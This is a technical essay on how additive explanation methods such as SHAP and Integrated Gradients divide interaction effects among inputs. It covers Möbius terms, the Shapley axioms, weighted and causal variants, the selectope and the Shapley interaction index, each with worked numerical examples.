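# How additive attributions divide interaction effects among inputs

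## Additive attributions and what counts as an interaction

An additive attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its output for a reference case. Suppose a credit model scores an applicant at 640 and the reference applicant at 600. An additive attribution might assign +50 to income, −25 to a missed payment and +15 to the age of the account, for a total of 40 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies several widely used explanation methods as additive attributions, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

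Such a list is easy to read when each input changes the output by the same amount regardless of the other inputs' values, but in many models that amount depends on the other inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the example of negation in a sentiment model. Suppose the model scores an empty text at 0, "not" alone at 0, "good" alone at +3 and "not good" at −2. The score falls below zero only when both words are present. A list with one number per word has no entry for the pair, so the method needs a rule for assigning their joint effect to individual words.

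### From a model to a value function

The usual way to study joint effects is to switch inputs on and off and watch the output. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case to explain, and $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ the set of inputs, which may be table columns, words or patches of an image. Pick a subset $S$ of the inputs to count as present. Build a mixed case that takes its values from $x$ for the inputs in $S$ and from a reference case $x'$, the baseline, for all the others. Run the model on it and write down the output:

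$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Doing this for every subset yields $2^n$ numbers, from $v(\emptyset) = f(x')$, with every input absent, to $v(N) = f(x)$, with every input present. The function $v$ is called the value function. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the inputs are players and $v(S)$ is what the players in $S$ can earn together. The game records how much each subset produces but does not specify how its members split that amount. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) makes this separation explicit.

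Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a baseline value stands in for the absent input. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a zero vector in place of a word's embedding, a word outside the model's vocabulary, or the input's average over the training data. For images, a black picture is a common choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, take "input $i$ has its baseline value" to mean "input $i$ is not present". They concede that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that these methods may explain such models poorly.

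Sarpong and Commey list two alternatives to a single reference case. The interventional value function fills the absent slots from many reference cases and averages the outputs. The conditional value function averages the output over cases that share the present values, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. All three options give one number per subset, and the arithmetic below uses only these numbers. A different choice gives a different $v$, and so can give different interactions.

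### Two inputs and four outputs

An interaction needs at least two inputs. A simple example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2$, where we explain the case $(1,1)$ relative to the baseline $(0,0)$. Each of the four subsets of the inputs gives one output.

| Inputs present | Output $v(S)$ | Part that no smaller subset explains |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 2 | 2 |
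| both | 7 | 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 |

The right-hand column holds the Möbius terms. The first input contributes 1 by itself and the second contributes 2. If they acted independently, they would produce 3 together, but they produce 7. The extra 4 appears only when both are present.

An additive attribution must nevertheless express the whole 7 as two numbers. If the first input takes a fraction $t$ of the joint 4, the shares are

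$$\phi_1 = 1 + 4t, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + 4(1 - t),$$

and they sum to 7 for every $t$. Can the outputs pick out the right $t$? One might try adding the inputs in sequence. If the first input comes first, the output climbs from 0 to 1 to 7, which credits the first input with 1 and the second with 6. In the opposite order it climbs from 0 to 2 to 7, which gives 5 and 2. Both sequences are correct readings of the same table.

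Choosing the shares that best reproduce the outputs also requires a rule about errors, which the table does not contain. No pair of shares summing to 7 can also match the solo outputs of 1 and 2. The first share exceeds the first input's solo output by $4t$ and the second exceeds the second input's by $4(1-t)$, so the two errors add up to 4 for any $t$ between 0 and 1. An analyst can move the error from one input to the other or spread it evenly.

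Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes a concept from game theory called the Harsanyi set, which contains every allocation obtainable by dividing each joint term among its members. In this example, the set is the line segment from $(1, 6)$ to $(5, 2)$. The Shapley value, the best-known rule, divides the joint term of 4 equally and gives the midpoint, $(3, 4)$.

In the two-input model, the division remains open even though every subset of the inputs has been observed, so the problem differs from a shortage of data. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) describes a case where more data would help. It studies what can be learned about the value of each memory from the logs of AI agents that look up stored memories before answering. Suppose there are four memories that contribute separately, and every logged episode retrieves exactly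 two. Adding the same amount to every memory's value and subtracting twice that amount from the baseline leaves the prediction for every recorded episode unchanged. One episode that retrieves a single memory and another that retrieves three are enough to remove this ambiguity.

### Möbius terms and discrete derivatives

For more than two inputs the same subtraction goes up one size at a time. The Möbius term of a set is its output minus the Möbius terms of all its smaller subsets:

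$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T), \qquad m(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset).$$

Working the recursion through gives a formula in the outputs alone, with alternating signs:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

For three inputs, writing $v(12)$ for $v(\{1,2\})$ and so on, this comes to

$$m(123) = v(123) - v(12) - v(13) - v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(\emptyset).$$

Moving the sum in the recursion to the other side shows that the terms rebuild the value function:

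$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

So the output for any subset is the sum of the Möbius terms of all its subsets, including itself. In the two-input case, $7 = 0 + 1 + 2 + 4$. If we solve for the terms from the smallest subset up, each equation introduces one new unknown, so only one list of terms fits a given $v$. The terms and the outputs therefore contain the same information, and the terms add no rule for dividing the 4 between the two inputs.

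According to Dehez, the economist John Harsanyi introduced these quantities in 1959 and called them dividends. Behnam and other machine-learning authors usually cite his 1963 paper, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. In Harsanyi's model, as Besner describes it, a player belongs at once to every coalition that contains it, and each coalition guarantees its members a payment. A player in a three-person game therefore has a claim on four dividends: its own, those of the two pairs it belongs to, and that of the trio. A dividend is also called a "synergy."

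Not every nonlinearity is an interaction in this sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example $a + b x_1^2 + c \sin x_2 + d x_1 x_2^2$, with a baseline of zero. The term $b x_1^2$ depends only on the first input and $c \sin x_2$ only on the second, so only $d x_1 x_2^2$ is an interaction. They define a pure interaction of a set of inputs as a function that depends on exactly the inputs in that set and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They prove that if every subset can have its own number, the Möbius terms are the only ones that meet four conditions: the numbers sum to the change in output; a set that contains an irrelevant input gets zero; adding a second model in which a set has no interaction leaves that set's number unchanged; and a set gets zero if varying its members, with all other inputs at baseline, never changes the output. The result relies mostly on the last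 condition, which depends on the baseline really representing absence.

A Möbius term measures a joint effect starting from nothing. Often one wants to know the joint effect when other inputs are already present, and for that the tool is the discrete derivative. For a single input $i$ and a context $T$ that does not contain it, the derivative is the ordinary marginal contribution,

$$\delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup i) - v(T).$$

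For a pair it is the change in one input's marginal contribution when the other arrives:

$$\delta_{ij} v(T) = v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T).$$

In the two-input example the second input adds 2 to the empty set and 6 once the first is present, and the difference is the familiar 4. A negative value means that each input reduces what the other adds. In "not good", with the scores above, the derivative is $-2 - 0 - 3 + 0 = -5$. The general formula, for a set $S$ and a context $T$ with no members in common, is

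$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{W \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |W|}\, v(T \cup W).$$

When $T$ is empty, this is the Möbius term of $S$. Otherwise, it also includes terms for larger interactions. *GRALIS* (2026) gives the identity for pairs, in which $\delta_{ij}v(T)$ equals the sum of the Möbius terms of all sets made up of $i$, $j$ and any subset of $T$. The terms for sets missing $i$ or $j$ cancel out.

### The three-way product

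A model with three inputs shows how much context can matter. Let $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdot x_3$, with $(1,1,1)$ as the case to explain and zero as the baseline for each input. The output is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 for the other seven subsets. The only nonzero Möbius term is $m(123) = 1$.

Whether inputs 1 and 2 interact in this model depends on input 3. Their discrete derivative is 0 when input 3 is absent and 1 when it is present. Any single number for the pair has to combine these two values, and the interaction indices in the literature combine them differently, so the product is a convenient test case.

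Game theorists call a value function of this type, equal to 1 when all members of some set are present and 0 otherwise, a unanimity game. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) recall in *Faith-Shap* the standard result that every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the Möbius terms as the weights. If a method respects weighted sums, its attributions for any model are therefore the same weighted sum of its attributions for the unanimity games.

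### Four axioms, and where they stop being enough

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the size $k$ of the largest set that receives its own number the "order of explanation". At order 1, only single inputs receive numbers, which is the plain additive attribution, and at order 2, pairs do too. Ten inputs have 1,023 Möbius terms, one for each non-empty subset, but get only 10 numbers at order 1 and 55 at order 2. Any order below the number of inputs $n$ leaves some sets without their own number. If those sets have non-zero terms, the method must move those terms to other sets or drop them.

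Four axioms are the usual starting point for deciding how. Write $I_S(v)$ for the number that a method gives to the set $S$.

- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its numbers are the same weighted sum of theirs. $I_S(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha I_S(v) + \beta I_S(w)$.
- Symmetry: if swapping input $i$ for input $j$ never changes the output, the two get equal numbers, alone and in the company of the same other inputs. If $v(S \cup i) = v(S \cup j)$ for every $S$ containing neither, then $I_{T \cup i}(v) = I_{T \cup j}(v)$ for every $T$ containing neither, up to the order of explanation.
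- Dummy: an input that never changes the output gets zero, and so does every set it belongs to. If $v(S \cup i) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $I_T(v) = 0$ whenever $i \in T$.
- Efficiency: all the numbers together account for the whole change in output. $\sum_{1 \le |S| \le k} I_S(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a slightly broader dummy axiom, which also covers an input that adds the same amount in every context. Such an input receives that amount as its individual attribution and takes part in no interaction.

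Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, at order 1, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all four axioms. For example, the inputs to the three-way product are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their shares equal. Efficiency makes the shares sum to 1, so each input gets one third. The same reasoning works for every unanimity game, where the dummy axiom gives inputs outside the set a share of zero. Linearity then extends the result to all value functions.

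Dhamdhere and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both point out that the argument fails at order 2. Even the two-input example has more than one admissible answer. The obvious answer assigns 1 to the first input, 2 to the second and 4 to the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe another method, Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value twice and passes a quarter of any pair's joint term to each member. It assigns 2, 3 and 2, which also sum to 7, and it satisfies all four axioms. However, it violates the separate requirement that a pure interaction of a pair should appear only under that pair.

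The two reports differ in their interaction budget, the part of the total assigned to sets of two or more inputs. The budget is 4 in the obvious report and 2 in the other. At order 1 it is zero by construction, so the single-input shares contain the whole joint effect.

For the three-way product at order 2 there is no obvious report, because the trio has no line of its own. Symmetry gives each single input the same number $a$ and each pair the same number $b$. Efficiency then requires

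$$3a + 3b = 1,$$

which is one equation in two unknowns. Setting $a = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and $b = 0$ puts everything on the single inputs and leaves an interaction budget of zero. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = \tfrac{1}{3}$ puts everything on the pairs. A negative $a$ is admissible too, and pushes the interaction budget above the total that the method is supposed to explain. To settle on one solution, Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom about where large interactions may go, while Tsai and colleagues look for the numbers that come closest to reproducing $v$ across all subsets. They arrive at different values of $a$ and $b$.

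## One share per input: dividing each interaction among its members

At order 1, we can no longer choose between different values of $a$ and $b$, because only single inputs receive numbers and the four axioms fix them. Few people who ask why an applicant scored 640 want to read the 1,023 Möbius terms of a ten-input model. Ten shares are short enough to read, and they add up to exactly the 40 points in question. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that SHAP appeals to people mainly because its shares add up to the total, and that the rule for dividing that total matters less.

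Conserving the total determines the division only in combination with all three of the other axioms. Without the dummy axiom, one could give every input $v(N)/n$, a rule that *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) calls the equal-division solution. Each input in the two-input example would then get 3.5, and if a third input were added that the model ignores, it would get as much as the other two. Without linearity, one could give zero to inputs that do nothing and divide the total equally among the rest. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule of this kind. It gives 1.5 to each input of the purely additive model $x_1 + 2x_2$, an undesirable result. Without symmetry, any division on the segment from $(1,6)$ to $(5,2)$ is allowed.

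### Equal division of every Möbius term

The uniqueness argument also yields a formula for the shares, which *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) sets out briefly. Each member of a set $T$ has a share of $1/|T|$ in its unanimity game, and weighting these shares by the Möbius terms gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value therefore divides each joint term equally among the inputs it involves. In the two-input example, the inputs receive $1 + \tfrac{4}{2} = 3$ and $2 + \tfrac{4}{2} = 4$, which is the midpoint of the segment of possible divisions.

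In "not good", the joint term is −5, so "not" gets −2.5 and "good" gets $3 - 2.5 = +0.5$. A reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell that "good" is strongly positive on its own and that the combination is strongly negative.

The more common definition starts from orders of arrival. Let the inputs arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in output at its arrival, and average over all $n!$ orders:

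$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^\pi \cup i) - v(P_i^\pi) \big],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of inputs that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. The two orders of the two-input example again average to $(3,4)$.

In the unanimity game of $T$, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $T$ arrives, so that member gets all the credit. Each member is the last of $T$ to arrive in a fraction $1/|T|$ of the orders, so its average credit is $1/|T|$. Both formulas preserve weighted sums, and every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so formulas that agree on unanimity games agree on every value function.

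Many orders put the same inputs before $i$. Grouping them gives a formula in marginal contributions,

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \delta_i v(S).$$

Dehez interprets these weights as a two-stage lottery. The first stage draws how many inputs are present, with every number equally likely, and the second draws which ones. Contexts in which nearly every input is absent therefore get the same total weight as contexts in which nearly every input is present.

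### Methods as rules for distributing synergies

The equal-division formula suggests a general way to compare attribution methods, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn develop. Under linearity, a method's shares for a model are the sum of its shares for the model's synergies. Efficiency requires the shares of each synergy to add up to the whole synergy, and the dummy axiom limits them to the set's members. Methods can still differ in how large a share each member gets. The Shapley value is the only linear attribution that makes these shares equal, a result Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit to Michel Grabisch (1997).

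For continuous inputs there is more to work with than one number per set. As the case $x$ varies, so does each Möbius term, which makes it a function of $x$, and a rule can take account of that function's shape. Integrated Gradients does. It multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by the average slope of the model along the straight line from baseline to case:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

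Take a monomial $f(x) = x_1^{m_1} \cdots x_n^{m_n}$ with a baseline of zero, and write $M$ for the sum of the exponents. At position $t$ on the line, the slope in direction $i$, multiplied by $x_i$, equals $m_i\, t^{M-1} f(x)$. Integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{m_i}{M}\, f(x).$$

Integrated Gradients divides a monomial in proportion to its exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is $x_1^{100} x_2$ at the point $(2,2)$, where the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives half to each input, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to the first and 1/101 to the second. In the running example, the exponents in the joint term $4x_1x_2$ are equal, so both methods give the attributions $(3,4)$.

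The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both conserve the total and ignore irrelevant inputs. This is consistent with the uniqueness of the Shapley value because the uniqueness theorem covers only rules that work from the value function $v$. At the point $(1,1)$, the models $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same output for all four subsets, so every such rule must give them the same attributions. Integrated Gradients can give them different attributions because it uses the slopes between the baseline and the case, which $v$ does not include.

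Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the 100-to-1 division much more equitable, and the model's sensitivity to each input gives this view some support. Near $(2,2)$, cutting the first input by 1% lowers the output by about 63%, while cutting the second by 1% lowers it by 1%. However, if an engineer stores $z = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the model becomes $z \cdot x_2$. Its predictions stay the same, but Integrated Gradients now gives one half to each input. The Shapley value gives halves in both versions. The exponents are a good guide to the division only if the scale used to record the input is meaningful.

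For models that are not monomials, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition: as Taylor polynomials approach a model, their attributions must approach the model's attribution. Together with linearity, this condition lets a rule for monomials determine the attributions for every analytic function. Integrated Gradients is the only such method that divides each monomial among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. Networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) are not analytic, although smooth functions can approximate them closely. Integrated Gradients is also undefined for some functions. For example, it gives no attribution for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because the straight line between these points runs along the crease where the slopes do not exist.

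### Small steps inside each interaction

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) combines the two approaches. It explains the change from one case to a counterfactual, for example from a rejected loan applicant to an altered version whom the model accepts. It leaves the size of each Möbius term unchanged. To divide a term among its inputs, it cuts each input's move into $m$ equal steps, treats each step as a separate player, computes the steps' Shapley values and adds up the values for each input. With one step per input, this is equal division. As the steps shrink, the shares for a smooth model converge to those from Integrated Gradients applied to the joint effect.

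Their test model is $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, with every input moving from 0 to 1, so the first two inputs have a joint term of 1. Suppose each of these two moves in two equal steps, with the steps taken in random order. Each step by the first input adds half the squared position of the second, which has taken zero, one or two steps with equal probability. The first input's expected share over its two steps is therefore the average of $0$, $\tfrac14$ and $1$, which is $\tfrac{5}{12}$, and the second gets the remaining $\tfrac{7}{12}$. As the number of steps grows, the shares approach $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, in proportion to the inputs' exponents.

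Belahcen and Mussard call this limit the ground truth and equal division biased. But the straight-line path defines that truth, so the test shows that their method reaches its intended limit, not that the limit is right. The same doubt applies to their medical example, a heart disease model in which cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measure share a joint term of 0.0103. Equal division gives each input about +0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the others +0.0069 and +0.0077. Belahcen and Mussard describe cholesterol's positive sign under equal division as an error that could misdirect treatment. The negative sign does reflect the model's real behavior between the two patients, but nothing outside the model confirms that a negative share of the whole change is correct.

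Inputs without intermediate values pose another problem. In Belahcen and Mussard's loan example, a checking account and a clean credit history have a joint term of about 0.132. Equal division gives each input 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP splits the term into 0.114 and 0.018. For categorical inputs, they propose mixing the outputs at the two endpoints in proportion to the distance travelled between them. If both inputs in a pair are categorical, the joint effect then grows as the product of the two distances, and the division is equal again. An unequal division between two yes/no inputs has to come from model outputs at values between yes and no, which no applicant can have.

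### Division by weights or by causal order

A rule can also favour some inputs for reasons that lie outside the model. Shapley himself allowed for this in 1953. As Dehez recounts, one assigns each input a positive weight $w_i$ and divides each Möbius term in proportion to the weights:

$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in T} w_j}\, m(T).$$

With weights of 3 and 1, the two-input example gives shares of $1 + 3 = 4$ and $2 + 1 = 3$, the reverse of the equal division. Dehez reports Guillermo Owen's 1968 warning that a larger weight can mean a smaller share, so the weights are not a reliable measure of importance. In "not good", raising the weight of "good" from 1 to 3 while "not" stays at 1 lowers the share of "good" from +0.5 to −0.75, because the larger weight gives "good" more of a negative interaction.

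Causal knowledge offers a less arbitrary reason for unequal treatment. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom and drop symmetry. They average over orders of arrival with unequal probabilities, for instance using only orders in which causes come before their effects. Their motive is redundancy. Suppose one input determines another, and either of them alone tells the model everything that both do:

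$$v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = c, \qquad v(\emptyset) = 0.$$

The joint term is $-c$. Equal division gives each input $c/2$, and putting the cause first gives it $c$ and the effect zero.

The same order has the opposite effect when inputs reinforce each other. In the running example, adding the first input first gives it 1 and the second input 6, with the entire joint term going to the second. An analyst who puts causes first to give them more credit will succeed when the inputs are redundant, but will give them less credit when the inputs are complementary.

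Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their causal order placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other inputs, which include marital status, education and working class. Sex had a relatively small share under equal division but the largest share under the causal order, because it predicts several of the later inputs. The larger share measures what sex contributes while those inputs are still unknown. This is useful for studying discrimination, but it doesn't measure the model's direct use of sex. Kumar and colleagues consider the results' sensitivity to such prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. The software package *shapr* (2025) implements this approach and lets the user choose a full or partial causal order.

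### The set of all divisions

The Harsanyi set of all non-negative divisions is also called the selectope. Derks, Haller and Peters (2000) build it from selectors in *The selectope for cooperative games*. A selector picks one member of every set to receive that set's whole Möbius term, and the selectope contains the resulting allocations and all their weighted averages. Dehez reports that Valery Vasil'ev and a group around Peter Hammer studied it independently in the 1970s.

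Each order of arrival defines a selector that assigns each interaction term to the last of its members to arrive. Three inputs have 6 orders but 24 selectors, because there are two choices for each of the three pairs and three for the trio (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24), so some selectors match no order. For example, if a selector assigns the term of inputs 1 and 2 to input 1, and the term of all three to input 2, then input 1 would have to arrive both after and before input 2.

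Any fixed selector satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, even if it isn't based on an order, although Frye and colleagues state that only order-based shares satisfy all three. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when input 1 and at least one of inputs 2 and 3 are present. Its joint terms are +1 for the pair 12, +1 for the pair 13 and −1 for the trio. The selector above gives input 2 a share of −1, although adding input 2 never lowers the output. An order-based share could not be negative here because it is an average of marginal contributions. The claim therefore needs a further condition that an input that never lowers the output must not get a negative share.

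Even without choosing a rule, one can compute how far the choice could move a share. Each member's portion of a term lies between nothing and all of it, so

$$m(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \min\big(m(T), 0\big) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; m(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \max\big(m(T), 0\big).$$

For "good" in "not good", the range is −2 to +3, so even the sign of its share depends on the rule. When the range is narrow, the choice of non-negative division hardly matters. The cholesterol share of −0.0044 would fall outside the corresponding range for its joint term because it is a negative portion of a positive number. Aumann-SHAP can therefore produce attributions outside the selectope.

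Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend that analysts choose from this set according to their question. They argue that the axioms that single out equal division come from cooperative games and provide little justification for using it to explain a model. One of their examples divides the variance of $f = X_1 + X_2$ when a third input, absent from the formula, has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first. The Shapley value assigns $\rho^2/4$ of the variance to that third input, or 16% at a correlation of 0.8, while a proportional rule assigns it nothing. They still consider the choice of value function more important than the choice of division, because no division can correct a value function that measures the wrong thing.

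### Equal shares in a product model

Kumar and colleagues press a more basic objection to equal division. In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value behaves as one would hope: input $i$ gets $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. Now take a product of $d$ independent inputs, each with an average of zero:

$$f(x) = x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdots x_d.$$

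If any input is absent, its average of zero takes its place and makes the product zero. Only the full set has a non-zero output, so every input gets an equal share, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. For example, the values 10, 1 and 0.1 have a product of 1, and each input gets one third.

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games, and quote game theorists who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". But the equal shares in their example don't depend on additivity. All $d$ inputs are interchangeable in this value function, so symmetry makes the shares equal and efficiency fixes them at $f(x)/d$. Their own alternative rule, which drops additivity, gives the same shares. So does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, since all the exponents are 1. Additivity matters when a model adds other terms to such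 a product, because it requires the product to still be divided equally within the sum.

One defense of equal shares is that each factor is equally necessary, since setting either the 10 or the 0.1 to zero makes the output zero. Dehez calls one player necessary for another if the second contributes nothing without the first, and here every factor is necessary for every other. It is also not obvious that the largest factor should get a larger share. Raising the 0.1 by 0.1 doubles the output, whereas raising the 10 by 0.1 adds 1%. If the question is how much each input's presence contributes to the output, I think equal shares are the right answer, and the objection concerns a different question.

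Someone may still reasonably want to know which values made the product large or small compared with an ordinary case, and zero is a poor reference for that question. Suppose the ordinary case has the value 1 for every factor, which leaves a product unchanged. The factor of 10 then gets +4.95, the factor of 1 gets zero and the factor of 0.1 gets −4.95. The rule still divides every joint term equally, so the insensitivity to values comes from using a zero reference with a product.

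The defence also has a weakness, because equal shares do not show that the inputs are necessary. Three models illustrate this, each with two inputs that move from 0 to 1.

| Model | Output with one input present | Joint term | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ (both needed) | 0 | +1 | ½, ½ |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (either suffices) | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ (no interaction) | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |

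Removing one input eliminates all of the output in the first model, none in the second and half in the third, yet the shares are identical. With more inputs, the shares can reflect some of these differences. Kumar and colleagues cite a case from the philosophy of explanation in which beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they carry at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is, and Kumar and colleagues see this as fundamentally at odds with an additive split. For a beetle with both mutations, equal division gives the temperature $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ and each mutation $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$. This ranking agrees with the human preference, but the shares don't show that the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is.

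In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) formalize this loss of information by proving that SHAP values are enough to settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class contains no interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training a generalized additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, one per input, and seeing whether it matches the accuracy of the model under study. If it does, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. On a bird-classification task, they found a large gap in accuracy between the two models.

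Failing the check is a useful warning, but passing it proves less, as another of their theorems implies. With correlated inputs and the conditional value function, even a purely additive model can have joint terms. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Each input also predicts part of the other, so $v(1) = (1+\rho)x_1$ and $v(2) = (1+\rho)x_2$, and the joint term is $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$. An additive model fits $f$ perfectly, yet the shares still include this interaction, divided equally between the two inputs.

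## The Shapley interaction index: interactions scored beside the shares

An analyst can leave the shares unchanged and report the interactions in a second list. With two inputs, that list has one entry, the joint term, which distinguishes the three models whose shares were all ½ and ½. With more inputs, a pair can have a different joint effect for each subset of the other inputs, so its score has to summarise many values.

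Guillermo Owen proposed such a summary for pairs in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Grabisch and Roubens then gave it a set of axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, although their reference list includes Owen's 1972 paper.

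### An average over contexts

The index for a pair is a weighted average of its discrete derivatives:

$$I(ij) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \binom{n-2}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_{ij} v(T).$$

The weights follow the same two-stage lottery as the Shapley value, applied to the $n-2$ inputs outside the pair. For a set $S$ of $s$ inputs the formula becomes

$$I(S) = \frac{1}{n-s+1} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-s}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_S v(T),$$

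and for a single input it reduces to the Shapley value. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure. Fuse the members of $S$ into one artificial input, put all the inputs in a random order, and compute the discrete derivative of $S$ in the context of whatever precedes the fused input. The index is the average over all orders.

In the three-way product, the two derivatives of inputs 1 and 2, 0 without input 3 and 1 with it, each have a weight of one half, so

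$$I(12) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12.$$

By symmetry, the other two pairs also score ½. The trio has no inputs outside it, so its score is its Möbius term, 1.

The index also has a short form in Möbius terms, which Grabisch and Roubens give:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}.$$

A pair's score is the sum of the pair's own term, half of each three-way term that includes the pair, a third of each such four-way term, and so on. It equals the pair's own term if no larger interaction involves both inputs.

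A pair of inputs can interact and still score zero, because positive joint effects in some contexts can cancel negative ones in others when averaged, as happens in a three-way majority vote. For a trio, Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a score of zero means no simultaneous interaction of all three on average. Two of the three inputs may still interact strongly.

### The recursive axiom

Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom do not determine the weights on the contexts. Grabisch and Roubens settle them with a recursive axiom. In words, the interaction of a set equals the interaction of the set without input $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus the same interaction when $j$ is always absent. For a pair, the smaller set is a single input and its "interaction" is its Shapley value. So the pair's score is the change in one input's share when the other input is always present instead of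 always absent:

$$I(ij) = \phi_i(\text{$j$ always present}) - \phi_i(\text{$j$ always absent}).$$

In the three-way product, fixing input 2 as present leaves a product of inputs 1 and 3, in which input 1 has a share of ½. Fixing input 2 as absent makes the output always zero, so the share of input 1 is 0. The difference is ½, which equals the average over contexts. In the running two-input example, the difference is $5 - 1 = 4$ for the first input's share and $6 - 2 = 4$ for the second's. The two differences always agree because $\delta_{ij}$ is symmetric in the two inputs.

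The two shares in this difference come from two smaller games, each with $n-1$ inputs. Neither necessarily equals the input's ordinary share, which is ⅓ in the three-way product.

Grabisch and Roubens base the axiom on merging two inputs. If inputs $i$ and $j$ always appear together, the share of the merged input should equal the share of $i$ without $j$, plus the share of $j$ without $i$, plus their interaction. In the two-input example, this gives $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$. They extend the idea to larger sets in two ways and prove that the two versions are equivalent, given the other axioms. Only one index satisfies all the axioms and agrees with the Shapley value on single inputs.

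Nearly all of this result comes from the recursive axiom, which determines every larger score from the single-input values. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that the other axioms are then needed only for single inputs, and they call the recursive axiom "tailor-made". They replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are sets whose members change nothing until all of them are present. Such a set behaves like one input, so its interaction score should equal the merged input's share. In the three-way product, inputs 1 and 2 form a partnership. Merging them leaves a product of two inputs, and the merged input's share is ½.

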